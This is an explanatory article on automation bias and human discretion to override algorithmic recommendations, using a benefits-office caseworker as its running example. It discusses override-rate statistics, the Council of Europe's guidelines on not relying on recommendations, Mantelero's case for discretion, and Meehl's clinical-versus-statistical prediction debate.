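# Human discretion to override algorithmic recommendations, and automation bias

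## What it means to override a recommendation

Courts, benefit offices, hospitals and insurers use computer programs to advise their staff on decisions about people, such as whom to release before trial, whose payments to stop, and which treatment to cover. In most cases a person still signs the decision and has some discretion, meaning the authority to decide against the advice. A decision that does so is an override. Much of the research in this area concerns automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, because the right to disagree does little to help claimants or patients if staff rarely use it.

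For example, a caseworker in a benefits office might open a claim and see a risk score of 60% and the words "suspend payment" beside the claimant's name. The score comes from a statistical program fitted to old claims. It means, roughly, that 60 in every 100 similar past claims turned out to contain an overpayment. She can click to accept the suggestion or keep the payments going.

The prediction, recommendation and decision here are separate, though easily confused. The 60% is a prediction, an estimate of something nobody in the office knows yet. "Suspend payment" is a recommendation, a computer output that gives a human decision-maker either a decision to take or a score tied to one. The decision is whatever the caseworker then enters under her own name.

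Someone has to choose the cut-off above which the system recommends suspending a payment, and the choice depends on how bad the office thinks each kind of mistake is. If p is the probability of an overpayment, M the harm of missing one and S the harm of stopping a correct payment, then suspending does less expected harm than paying when p × M > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently when p > S / (S + M). If the office counts the two mistakes as equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and our claimant's score of 60 produces advice to suspend. If it counts a wrongly stopped payment as twice as bad as a missed overpayment, the cut-off rises to about 67%, and the same score produces advice to pay. The caseworker sees only the advice, not the judgement about harm behind it.

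People also make choices earlier, when they design the program. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that wants a program to identify good employees. The company must first decide whether a good employee is one who sells the most or one who is never late. If it chooses punctuality, and its poorer staff live further out and get stuck in traffic, the program will rate them lower however well they sell. Organisations that use such programs often have no part in these choices, because they buy systems in which the developer has already made them.

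### Discretion, deference and bias

When the caseworker overrides a recommendation, she may disagree with the cut-off or with the prediction. She may accept that the chance of an overpayment is 60% but think the office sets its cut-off too low. Or she may doubt that 60% is right for this claimant because she has private information, meaning facts about the case that the program lacks. Perhaps the claimant rang that morning to explain that the second income on file was a one-off payment of arrears. An office could consistently welcome overrides based on the phone call and forbid overrides based on her views about the cut-off, since setting the cut-off is not her job.

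A caseworker's discretion is formal if the rules grant it, and effective if she can use it without penalty and with enough time and information to form a view. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines a "human-in-the-loop" as a decision-maker who "retains discretionary power to override" an AI system's recommendations. Read literally, this definition requires only formal discretion. It would include a caseworker who has sixty files to clear in a morning and must write a page of reasons for every override but none when she agrees. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes an earlier observation that people in this position often end up as a "rubber stamp" because they lack the time, context or skills to decide the individual case properly.

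Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that some decision-makers may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. They may be blamed anyway. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* uses the academic Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when a complicated automated system fails as a whole. So a caseworker could have good reason to fear both overriding and agreeing, and which she fears more will depend on what her managers check.

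A caseworker defers when she follows a recommendation without forming a judgement of her own. Deference is different from agreement. If one caseworker suspends a claim because she has read the file and concluded that something is wrong, she agrees with the recommendation. A colleague who suspends it after only a glance at the screen has deferred, though the office's records show the same click for both. The Straits Times reports that two academics at the Wharton business school have proposed a more dramatic name for such behaviour, "cognitive surrender". Deferring need not be a mistake. If the program is right more often than the caseworker, and she has four minutes per file, she may do better by her claimants on average when she defers.

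Automation bias is a tendency rather than a single act, and is by definition a fault. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Parasuraman and Manzey explain in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when the caseworker suspends the payment although a letter in the file accounts for the extra income. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she pays the next claim without noticing that its address belongs to an empty building. The terms come from experiments on automated aids in settings such as aviation.

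Omission errors are harder for an office to see. If managers count overrides only among flagged claims, they leave out the claim from the empty building, because there was no visible advice to override. It makes more sense to treat the absence of a flag as a recommendation too, in this case to pay as normal, so that an omission error also counts as following wrong advice.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which they reject automated advice that would have improved the decision. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with potentially fatal consequences for the patient. One person can make both errors. In selective adherence, a person follows advice when it fits her prior beliefs or stereotypes and rejects it when it doesn't. The same caseworker might, for example,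 accept every suggestion to suspend when the claimant is a young man but question the suggestion when the claimant is a pensioner.

### Why the override rate proves little

Judging whether someone follows advice too often requires knowing whether the advice was right. The advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or override it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
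|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Right decision | Wrong decision (over-reliance) |
| **Person overrides it** | Wrong decision (under-reliance) | Right decision |

The terms in brackets follow the usage of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice. The bottom right cell is accurate only when the caseworker has two options. If she can pay, suspend or ask for more documents, she can reject wrong advice and still make the wrong decision.

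Suppose the advice is right in 90 of 100 cases and she overrides it in 5 of the 100. Her override rate, the share of recommendations she doesn't follow, is 5%. How well she did depends on how many of those five recommendations were wrong. The formulas of Schoeffer and colleagues give the best and worst possible results, and the average result for someone who can't tell good advice from bad and in effect picks the five at random.

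| | All 5 fall on wrong advice | All 5 fall on right advice | 5 at random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 90 | 85 | 85.5 |
| Follows wrong advice | 5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Overrides right advice | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Overrides wrong advice | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Right decisions** | **95** | **85** | **86** |
| **Override rate** | **5%** | **5%** | **5%** |

If she had accepted every recommendation, 90 decisions would have been right. So a caseworker with the same 5% override rate could do anywhere from five decisions in a hundred better than the program to five worse. Overriding at random would put her much nearer the bottom of that range than the top, because most of the advice is good and a random override will usually reject good advice.

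The override rate is somewhat informative if one also knows how accurate the advice is. If ten of the hundred recommendations are wrong and she overrides only five, she must have followed at least five wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues would call this over-reliance, because she follows the advice 95 times although it is right only 90 times. If she instead overrides more than 20, she must make fewer than 90 right decisions, because even if she catches all ten errors, her other overrides reject more than ten good recommendations. Between these limits, one can infer very little from the rate about whether she overrides the right recommendations.

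An office will often not know the accuracy. If the caseworker suspends a payment, an investigator may establish whether there was an overpayment. But if she overrides the recommendation and keeps paying, the claim may well go uninvestigated, and nobody will learn whether she was right.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had independently determined the correct answers, and the researchers selected listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so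 an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. About 64% of the final decisions were right, compared with the 75% that would have been right if participants had accepted all the advice.

Participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not nearly enough to justify overriding so often. They were lay people who received a flat fee of £2.50 and had no stake in the price of the car, so one shouldn't expect the same percentages from a judge or a nurse. Still, the results show how little the overall override rate of 30.5% reveals without this breakdown.

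Comparing groups in the same experiment makes the override rate even harder to use as a management measure. One group saw only the program's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with a written explanation. The first group overrode 35.1% of the advice and the second 25.9%. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% versus 61.8%) but caught less of the wrong advice (35.4% versus 43.8%), although the differences on wrong advice across all four groups in the experiment were small enough to be chance. The fuller display mostly made people agree more, which improves accuracy when the advice is usually right. A manager who saw only the falling override rate couldn't tell whether staff had learned to use the tool or had stopped checking it.

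*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) advises evaluating people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction more formally. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and separately considers how well the person can tell cases apart and the losses that result when they can't.

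Even the full table can't show who deferred to the advice, because the caseworker who read the file and the colleague who only glanced at the screen fall in the same cell of the top row. One way to distinguish them is to ask for a judgement before showing the advice and then see who changes their mind. But according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), nobody can infer reliance from a case where the first judgement already matches the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real jobs don't include this step. The caseworker saw "suspend payment" the moment she opened the claim, so there is no record of what she would have thought without it. Outside the laboratory, researchers therefore have to look for indirect signs, such as how long people spend on a file or whether their decisions change when the advice is wrong.

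Her situation raises three questions. The first is when she may decline the recommendation and what reasons she must give. The second is whether the arguments for giving her that freedom hold up, given that when there are two options, her overrides help overall only if the recommendation was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. The third is what people in her position actually do when they have seen the advice and have more files waiting.

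## The Council of Europe's rule on not relying on recommendations

In January 2017 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, addressed big data in its *Guidelines on the protection of individuals with regard to the processing* (2017). Under paragraph IV.7.4, a human decision-maker who has "reasonable arguments" should have "the freedom not to rely on the result of the recommendations". The paragraph concerns the person who has to sign a decision, whereas most comparable texts protect the person it affects.

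### Convention 108 and its committee

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though every EU country belongs to both. In 1981 it produced Convention 108, a treaty on the automatic processing of personal data. According to *Framing Big Data in the Council of Europe and the EU* (de Hert and Papakonstantinou, 2020), it was the only binding international instrument on data protection until the EU passed a directive in 1995. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty, and the Council of Europe recorded Senegal as the 50th party from 1 December 2016.

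Article 18 of the treaty sets up a Consultative Committee of the parties, which wrote the guidelines. Most of the participants listed in the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2017) of the committee's June meeting were staff from data protection authorities and justice ministries, who can't make law. Mantelero, the Turin law professor who drafted the guidelines, describes them in *Towards a big data regulation based on social and ethical values* (2017) as non-binding practical instructions for applying the Convention's principles. De Hert and Papakonstantinou think such "soft law" still has some indirect force, because organisations expect courts and data protection authorities to take it into account. So ignoring paragraph 7.4 doesn't in itself breach the treaty, but a benefits office that does so may find it harder to justify its decisions to a regulator.

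The committee adopted the text by written procedure, without a vote at a meeting. Of the 50 voting members, Germany and Ireland objected, and Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained. A search found no reasons for their positions: the footnote that records the vote only lists the countries, and the decisions of the June 2017 meeting don't mention the vote. The drafting papers may record the disagreement, because the committee's bureau had asked for written comments in October 2016 and discussed the draft with a representative of the International Chamber of Commerce. A month later Franklin (2016), in *T-PD-BUR40 : call for comments*, forwarded a further request for comments to a mailing list on internet rights. The two governments objected to the whole document, and only one of its nine sections deals with human decision-making, so their votes are not evidence that either opposed paragraph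 7.4.

### The six paragraphs on human decisions

The guidelines use "big data" broadly, to include software that analyses large datasets to make predictions about people. A risk score fitted to many old benefit claims would count. The guidelines are written mainly for rule-makers, "controllers" (the organisations that decide how to process the data) and "processors" (those that process it).

Section IV.7 opens with the general aim that people should keep their independence when they take part in decisions based on big data. Paragraph 7.2 adds that decisions should take all the circumstances into account and not rest merely on information stripped of its context. Mantelero's article describes the problem this would address. Analytics sorts people into groups and predicts how each group will behave, and organisations then treat everyone in a group alike, although a particular member may not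 fit the pattern. The claimant who rang about the arrears is one such member, because a one-off payment of arrears may look just like a hidden second income in the data.

Paragraph 7.3 applies when a decision has legal effects or might significantly affect someone's rights. If that person asks, the human decision-maker should explain the reasoning underlying the processing and what it means for them. Our caseworker couldn't do this if she had only a score of 60% and the words "suspend payment". She would need to be told which facts had raised the score, both to explain it and to judge whether to trust it, so an office that followed paragraph 7.3 would also make paragraph 7.4 easier to use.

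The freedom in paragraph 7.4 is slightly wider than a freedom to override, because the caseworker might set the score aside, read the file and still suspend the payment for her own reasons. She needs "reasonable arguments", which the committee didn't define. Presumably these must be specific enough to justify setting aside this particular recommendation, rather than a general objection to using computers. Under the paragraph's wording, she "should be allowed" this freedom, so it is for her employer or the legislature to grant. The paragraph gives her no right that she could enforce against a manager who refuses.

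De Hert and Papakonstantinou summarise the section as recommending human intervention, with enough power to deviate, whenever a decision is likely to affect people significantly. Their summary is narrower than the text, because the threshold of significant effect comes from the paragraph on explanations. Paragraph 7.4 has no threshold, so read literally it also covers small decisions, such as which claimant to ring first.

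If there are signs of direct or indirect discrimination, controllers and processors should demonstrate that there was none (paragraph 7.5). People affected by a decision have the right to challenge it before a competent authority (paragraph 7.6). Suppose the caseworker notices that the program mostly flags claimants with foreign names. The office would have to show that this wasn't discrimination, even if she hadn't proved that it was. Until then, she would probably have a reasonable argument for not relying on the flags.

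### The 2019 guidelines on AI

Two years later the committee adopted a shorter set of guidelines on AI, which appeared with a report by Mantelero in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019). Guideline III.4 repeats the freedom of human decision-makers not to rely on recommendations but drops the condition of reasonable arguments. Unlike the 2017 text, it also gives a reason for the rule. Policy should preserve this freedom because over-reliance on AI and "fears of challenging decisions suggested by AI applications" could alter the autonomy of human intervention.

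Officials probably still need reasons for not relying on a recommendation. The 2019 guidelines don't withdraw the 2017 ones, and refer to them on risk assessment. Mantelero's report, on which the committee built, quotes paragraph 7.4 with its condition intact and doesn't suggest removing it. De Hert and Papakonstantinou remark that the short 2019 document explains poorly why it was necessary and raises the question of how it relates to the 2017 text. The committee most likely wanted to state the principle briefly for a different audience, since III.4 is in the part for legislators and policy makers.

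The change of audience makes sense for one of the two dangers, that a caseworker is afraid to disagree with the program. Her manager may be the cause, and a legislature can forbid managers to punish reasonable overrides. Over-reliance is harder to legislate against. No rule stops a caseworker who trusts the score too much from disagreeing with it, and telling her that she is free to disagree won't by itself give her a reason to. Training might help, but the 2019 guidelines recommend education for the public and professional training for AI developers, with nothing comparable for officials who use the systems.

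### How neighbouring texts differ

Article 9(1)(a) of Convention 108+, the modernised treaty that states began to sign in October 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automated processing, without having their views taken into consideration. The word "solely" greatly limits this right. If the caseworker clicks "suspend" after a glance at the screen, the office can argue that a person took the decision and that Article 9(1)(a) doesn't apply. EU and UK law have the same problem, which a later section covers. Paragraph 7.4 is useful because it deals with decisions in which a person takes part.

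In 2020, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asked member states, in Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1, to let people contest algorithmic decisions and obtain a decision that isn't automated.

The text most similar to paragraph 7.4 is the ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted in December 2018. Under its principle of user control, judges and other legal professionals should be able to examine the data behind a result and depart from it because of the particular features of the case. The reference to those features gives some indication of what counts as a good reason to depart.

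The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states that ratify it to ensure adequate oversight of AI systems. It largely leaves the means to them and grants individual officials no specific freedom to depart from a system's advice. The OECD's AI principles, first adopted in 2019, call for human oversight and, since their revision in 2024, for ways to override or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. "Override" here applies to a whole system, which is little help to a caseworker who doubts a single recommendation. Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, humans remain ultimately responsible even where they choose to rely on a machine. Taken alone, this would make caseworkers responsible for decisions without guaranteeing their freedom to reject a recommendation.

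### Mantelero's case for discretion

Mantelero's (2018) report, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, contains the fullest argument for the freedom not to rely on recommendations. The committee had asked its secretariat to look for consultants to prepare a preliminary report on AI, and it received Mantelero's draft in September 2018. The published version carries a notice that the opinions are his and don't necessarily reflect official policy.

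Mantelero argues that having a human decision-maker isn't enough to distinguish a human decision from an automated one, because several pressures push her towards the program's answer. Mathematical tools look objective, and their users may come to trust the picture of individuals that they produce. The data processing is complicated, so she can't easily check it. She is also a subordinate in her organisation and may fear sanctions if she ignores the result. If she keeps paying a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, the file will show that the program advised her to stop. If she follows that advice and wrongly suspends a valid one, she can cite it in her defence.

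Soon after the 2017 guidelines appeared, an article from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, also connected the guidelines' provision on the freedom not to rely on recommendations with trust in mathematics and the risk of sanctions. Noto La Diega's *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making* gives ten arguments against algorithmic decisions, including the psychology of conformity and the power of sanctions.

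These pressures are plausible, but Mantelero doesn't measure them. In support, he cites a warning by two American legal scholars, Brauneis and Goodman, that deference to algorithms "may weaken the decision-making capacity of government officials" over time, but this is also a prediction. Later sections cover experiments and field studies of how often people defer, including one about an American insurer whose staff allegedly faced discipline for departing from a program's estimate.

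Mantelero concludes that what matters is whether decision-makers have effective freedom, and he cites paragraph 7.4 as protecting it. Where people can't effectively oversee an AI system's decisions, he thinks the question becomes whether to use the system at all, and he wants the communities it would affect to join that discussion. He suggests that expert committees could help identify such cases but offers no criteria. An inspector would have to devise some. She couldn't judge from the override rate alone whether staff have effective freedom, so she might also check how many minutes they have for each file and what happened to the last person who overrode the program and turned out to be wrong.

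### The objection that humans err too

One objection is that if the program makes fewer mistakes than the caseworker, protecting her freedom to disagree with it allows her to harm claimants. The published 2019 report concedes more to this objection than Mantelero's 2018 draft did. The draft's discussion of bias opens by calling it the most critical issue for data-intensive applications, while the published version opens by accepting that accurate AI systems can reduce or even eliminate human bias. Both then give the same four reasons why human error doesn't excuse errors by machines.

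The first argument is that AI systems apply the same design repeatedly, so a flaw affects everyone in similar circumstances, "whereas a human error only affects an individual case". This overstates the contrast, because a caseworker who distrusts young men will make the same mistake every time one applies, and a badly written office manual can lead a hundred caseworkers to make the same mistake. Repetition also doesn't increase the total number of mistakes. If a program is wrong in 10% of 10,000 claims and the staff would be wrong in 15%, the program makes 1,000 mistakes and the staff 1,500, however the mistakes are distributed.

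Repetition does, however, support a better argument for discretion than Mantelero's, and one that doesn't depend on the state of AI in 2018. Suppose the program treats payments of arrears as hidden income. Of the 10,000 claims, 300 involve arrears, and in 270 of those the advice is wrong. If staff learn of this flaw and override the advice in all 300, they correct 270 mistakes and introduce 30, so the total number of wrong decisions falls from 1,000 to 760. Overriding helps on balance only when the advice is wrong more than half the time. The program is right in 90% of cases overall, but when its mistakes are repetitive, staff can find a type of case in which it is usually wrong.

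Mantelero's claim about error rates does depend on it. He accepted that AI had approached or surpassed human performance in some fields, such as labelling images, but held that its error rates were higher than people's for most complicated decisions. AI systems have improved so much since then that nobody should assume this of a particular task without testing it. The claim wasn't well supported even at the time. The published report adds a reference to a 2016 paper on predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Such an exercise treats the court's own decision as the right answer, so the program's error rate measures how often it disagrees with the judges and can't show whether judges or programs make more mistakes. Psychologists had also been reporting since the 1950s that simple formulas often do as well as experts or better, as the next section explains. But a benefits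 office may well be using an ordinary statistical model, which progress elsewhere in AI doesn't make more accurate. The office would have to compare that model's error rate with its own staff's.

Mantelero also argues that society accepts and excuses human error more readily than machine error, which affects people's willingness to adopt fallible AI. This may be right about attitudes, though they can change as people get used to the technology, but it doesn't show that human error is less harmful. A claimant who can't pay the rent is no better off because a person made the mistake. A stronger argument would be that claimants have an interest in dealing with someone who can hear their side, give reasons and answer for the result. But the caseworker satisfies that interest only if she really considers the case, not if she defers to the program and passes on its errors under her own name.

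The last reply is that counting harms is too crude, because it matters who suffers them and how badly. This seems right to me on grounds of both arithmetic and fairness, and it still applies.

Suppose a program wrongly stops 100 payments among 10,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 were born abroad. If 80 of the 100 mistakes fall on those 2,000, a claimant born abroad faces a 4% risk and everyone else a risk of 0.25%. The total of 100 doesn't show this difference. But caseworkers' mistakes may be just as lopsided, so this is a reason to measure both distributions and doesn't by itself favour the human. Mantelero adds that a precautionary approach requires organisations to prevent risks, not merely reduce harm. But an office that is cautious only about the program ignores the harm its staff already do without one.

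### What the rule leaves open

The committee didn't settle who judges whether an argument is reasonable. If a supervisor must approve each override in advance, the caseworker can do little more than make suggestions. If she decides for herself and the supervisor later reviews a few cases, she has real discretion and remains accountable for it. A claimant can use paragraph 7.6 to challenge an override that stops a payment, but nobody is likely to challenge one that continues a payment, so only the office would check those.

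The committee also did not settle whether the caseworker must write down her reasons. The guidelines require organisations to document their risk assessments, and paragraph 7.3 entitles claimants to the reasoning underlying the processing, but neither rule covers the caseworker's own reasons. Besides helping the office check her work, a record would support the "algorithm vigilance" that the 2019 guidelines call for, meaning continued monitoring of a system for harmful effects. For example, if thirty caseworkers each note that the program has misread a payment of arrears, the office can have the program repaired.

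Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The guidelines are meant to be general, and more specific advice for fields such as health or policing may complement them. Mantelero admits that the guidelines won't completely satisfy operators who want answers for their own field. A second article by Mantelero, *Regulating Big Data* (2017), contrasts the Council of Europe's reliance on principles with the detailed regulation that the EU prefers.

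A more basic puzzle is why paragraph 7.4 calls for arguments only when the caseworker departs from a recommendation. There is a fair case for this rule. If the advice is usually right, a careless override does more damage on average than careless agreement. Overrides also allow prejudice, since a caseworker can make exceptions for the claimants she likes. And an office with thousands of files may be unable to write reasons for all of them.

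The requirement to write reasons makes overriding the advice more work than following it. Let q be the caseworker's estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong. With two options, overriding gives the right decision with probability q and following gives it with probability 1 − q, so overriding improves her chances by 2q − 1. If she cares only about being right, she overrides whenever q is above 50%. Suppose the effort of writing the reasons counts as c to her, on a scale where one right decision is worth 1. She will then override only if 2q − 1 > c, or q > (1 + c) / 2. If c is 0.4, the threshold rises to 70%, and she will follow advice that she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. Having to write a page of reasons at the end of a long morning could easily have this effect.

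If staff had to justify agreement as fully as they justify overrides, the threshold would return to 50%, but they would have much more to write and might soon paste in the same sentence every time. An office could instead ask for a short note on every override and on a random sample of the recommendations that staff follow. Agreeing and overriding wouldn't take equal effort in every case, but staff would be less comfortable agreeing without thinking.

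Other principles support treating agreement with a recommendation and departure from it more equally. Under the European Law Institute's proposed *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022), the complexity or opacity of an automated system is no excuse for "an unreasoned, unfounded or arbitrary decision". This applies whether or not the decision matches the program's advice, so "the computer recommended it" would not be a sufficient reason. Paragraph 7.2 of the Council of Europe's guidelines has a similar effect, because a caseworker who must take all the circumstances into account can't simply accept the score. But only the paragraph on departing from advice mentions arguments, so a manager who reads it alone could conclude that agreement needs no justification.

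It is also unclear which arguments count. The phone call about the arrears surely does. The caseworker's opinion that the office sets its cut-off too low is more doubtful. It might be reasonable, but if every caseworker applied her own cut-off, claimants with identical files would get different decisions depending on who handled them. The hardest case is an experienced caseworker who feels that a score is wrong but can't explain why. Paragraph 7.4 seems to exclude her, because a feeling isn't an argument. Whether that is a loss depends on how often such feelings are right, which psychologists had been disputing for more than sixty years when the committee adopted its text.

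## Meehl's broken leg and the grounds for departing from a formula

The dispute over experts' feelings goes back largely to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. Meehl argued that formulas usually predict people's behaviour at least as well as experts do, but he also gave the best-known example of a good reason to ignore a formula. As Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a table of past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An observer who knows this should put the chance near zero.

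The exception is sound because broken legs are rare, decisive and absent from the table. Whoever built the table had too few cases to learn from. The observer doesn't have to weigh the broken leg against Glotz's love of films, because the leg is decisive, and she isn't counting the same fact twice, because the table leaves it out. A caseworker who distrusts a claimant for moving house three times would be counting the moves twice if the program had already raised his score for them.

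The more confident a prediction is, the stronger the evidence needed to overturn it. If the table gives Glotz a 90% chance of going, the odds are nine to one. By Bayes' rule, a new fact brings the odds below even only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes. A broken leg easily meets that condition. Suppose instead that he looked tired at lunch, and that this is twice as common on Fridays when he stays at home. His chance of going falls from 90% to about 82%. Although his tiredness is real, relevant and missing from the table, the observer should still predict that he will go.

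Meehl worried that experts would treat too many cases as broken legs. He imagined a clinician who says "This one is different" and replied that someone should count how often the clinician is right when he says so. If his record in those cases is still worse than the table's, people should ignore him. The book ends with the warning that "always the actuary will have the final word". In a 1989 article, the psychologist Robyn Dawes, with David Faust and Meehl, similarly argued that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and spoil more correct predictions than they repair. This could happen because nearly every file contains something unusual if one reads it closely enough, and most unusual facts, like looking tired, matter much less to the prediction than a broken leg does.

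### Experts against formulas

One of the earliest comparisons that Meehl found concerned parole in Illinois in the 1920s. As Recht describes it, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added up the scores. He then compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the parole board. The psychiatrists' predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's method. Their predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for his method. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess's method gave a prediction for every man.

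Later researchers pooled many such comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies of health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht gives one breakdown of the 136 comparisons: the formula was clearly ahead in 46%, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the experts were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review by Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues of 67 studies of mental health practitioners reached a similar result, with a 13% gain in accuracy for statistical methods in its most stringent sample. So experts often do about as well as a formula, but they seldom do much better.

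Recht thinks the result follows almost automatically from judging predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 claims look identical in the data and 60 of them contain an overpayment. Someone who predicts an overpayment every time is right 60 times. A caseworker with no further information who picks 60 claims by feel and clears the other 40 will, on average, be right about 36 of the first group and 16 of the second, or 52 in all. Recht shows more generally that, however predictions are scored, the best average score comes from giving the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded data, and that the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group.

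This argument assumes that the expert and the formula have the same information, as Meehl's question did. An observer who knows about a broken leg has more. In most of the contests the expert also works alone, which is a different task from seeing the formula's answer and deciding whether to depart from it. The contests give good reason to doubt a caseworker who reads the same data as the program and feels differently about it, but they are much weaker evidence against one who has just learned something by phone that the program doesn't have.

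### The break-even rule

Suppose a reviewer who chooses between two options in each case overrides n recommendations, of which k were wrong. She corrects k decisions and spoils n − k, so the number of right decisions changes by 2k − n. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her overrides improve the results only when more than half of them reject wrong recommendations.

A reviewer who is good at finding a formula's errors can still make the decisions less accurate overall. Suppose the formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides 80, of which 30 were errors. She corrects 30 decisions and spoils 50, so the number of right decisions falls from 900 to 880. Yet 37.5% of the recommendations she overrode were wrong, compared with 10% of all recommendations, so she was nearly four times as good as chance at finding errors. If she had picked her 80 cases at random, she would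 have caught about eight errors and ended up with about 836 right decisions.

To break even on her 80 overrides, she would have needed to catch 40 errors, five times as many as she would have caught by chance. If the formula had been right only 70% of the time, 40 would have been less than twice the number expected by chance. The same expert, with modest private information, can therefore improve on a poor formula but make decisions less accurate than a good one would.

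The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong, C_r the cost of rejecting right advice, and C_f the cost of following wrong advice. By the same reasoning that sets an office's cut-off, she should override when q × C_f is larger than (1 − q) × C_r, which means when

q > C_r / (C_r + C_f).

With equal costs the threshold is 50%. If rejecting right advice costs 1 and following wrong advice costs 4, it falls to 20%.

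With errors weighted this way, the reviewer's 80 overrides look much better. If she had followed every recommendation, the 100 errors would have done 400 units of harm. With her overrides, the 70 errors she missed did 280 units and the 50 decisions she spoiled did 50, for a total of 330. Her overrides reduced the harm the office did, even though they made it less accurate.

In a benefits office, how sure a caseworker should be before overriding an algorithm depends on what it recommends. Suppose wrongly stopping a payment is four times as bad as missing an overpayment. The caseworker should then override "suspend" when she thinks it more than 20% likely to be wrong, but override "pay" only when she thinks it more than 80% likely to be wrong.

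She can't justify an override by these harms alone if the office has already taken them into account in setting its cut-off. The cut-off would then be 80%, and the program would recommend suspension only when the estimated chance of a correct claim was below 20%. She would need a fact about the claimant that raised that chance above 20%. If the office had left the cut-off at 50%, the claimant with a score of 60% would have a 40% chance of being innocent, and the rule would justify an override. But it would also justify one for everybody with a score between 50% and 80%, so the sensible remedy is to move the cut-off.

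### Which grounds pass the test

Several kinds of reason could plausibly count as reasonable grounds, or what the Council of Europe calls "reasonable arguments", and not all of them are claims that the advice is inaccurate.

| Ground | Example | Claim about accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The file lists the same wage twice | Yes |
| Private information | The claimant rang to explain the arrears | Yes |
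| A case unlike those behind the model | The claim is for a benefit that began last month | Yes |
| A goal the model doesn't measure but the law requires | The law bars suspension while a child in the household is in hospital | No |
| Suspected discrimination | The program mostly flags people with foreign names | Sometimes |

Wrong input data is the easiest ground for an override to defend, but correcting the data often makes the override unnecessary. The caseworker can delete the duplicate wage and run the program again. If it still recommends suspension, the duplicate no longer gives her a reason to disagree. If she can't rerun it, she has to guess how much the mistake changed the score. Child-protection staff in Pennsylvania had to do this with the faulty scores described in a later section.

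Private information must pass the same test as the broken leg. Some people who are hiding income will also ring with an explanation, so the call about the arrears isn't conclusive. Suppose 30% of claimants with correct claims would make such a call and 10% of those with an overpayment would. The call is then three times as common among correct claims, so it cuts the odds of an overpayment from 1.5 to 1 down to 0.5 to 1, and the probability from 60% to 33%. If the two possible errors are equally bad, she should keep paying. But if the score had been 90%, the same call would have left a 75% chance of an overpayment, and she should have followed the advice unless she could check the story. Asking for the letter about the arrears may help more than thinking harder about the call.

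If a case is unlike the ones used to build the model, a caseworker has a reason to put little weight on the score, but no reason to think that the opposite of the advice is right. She needs an estimate from another source, perhaps what usually happens with similar benefits, and should override only if that estimate passes the threshold. This ground for overriding is also the most open to Meehl's suspicion, since a caseworker can say that anybody is different. It would be reasonable to ask her to name a feature that the old cases lacked.

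Sometimes the whole population no longer resembles the old cases. Recht calls this the most worrying of the statistical problems, because predictive rules can lose accuracy faster than organisations update them. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, while medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades. A caseworker might be the first to notice that the advice is out of date. But the fault would affect hundreds of claims, so the office should repair the program or withdraw its advice for those claims instead of waiting for her colleagues to notice.

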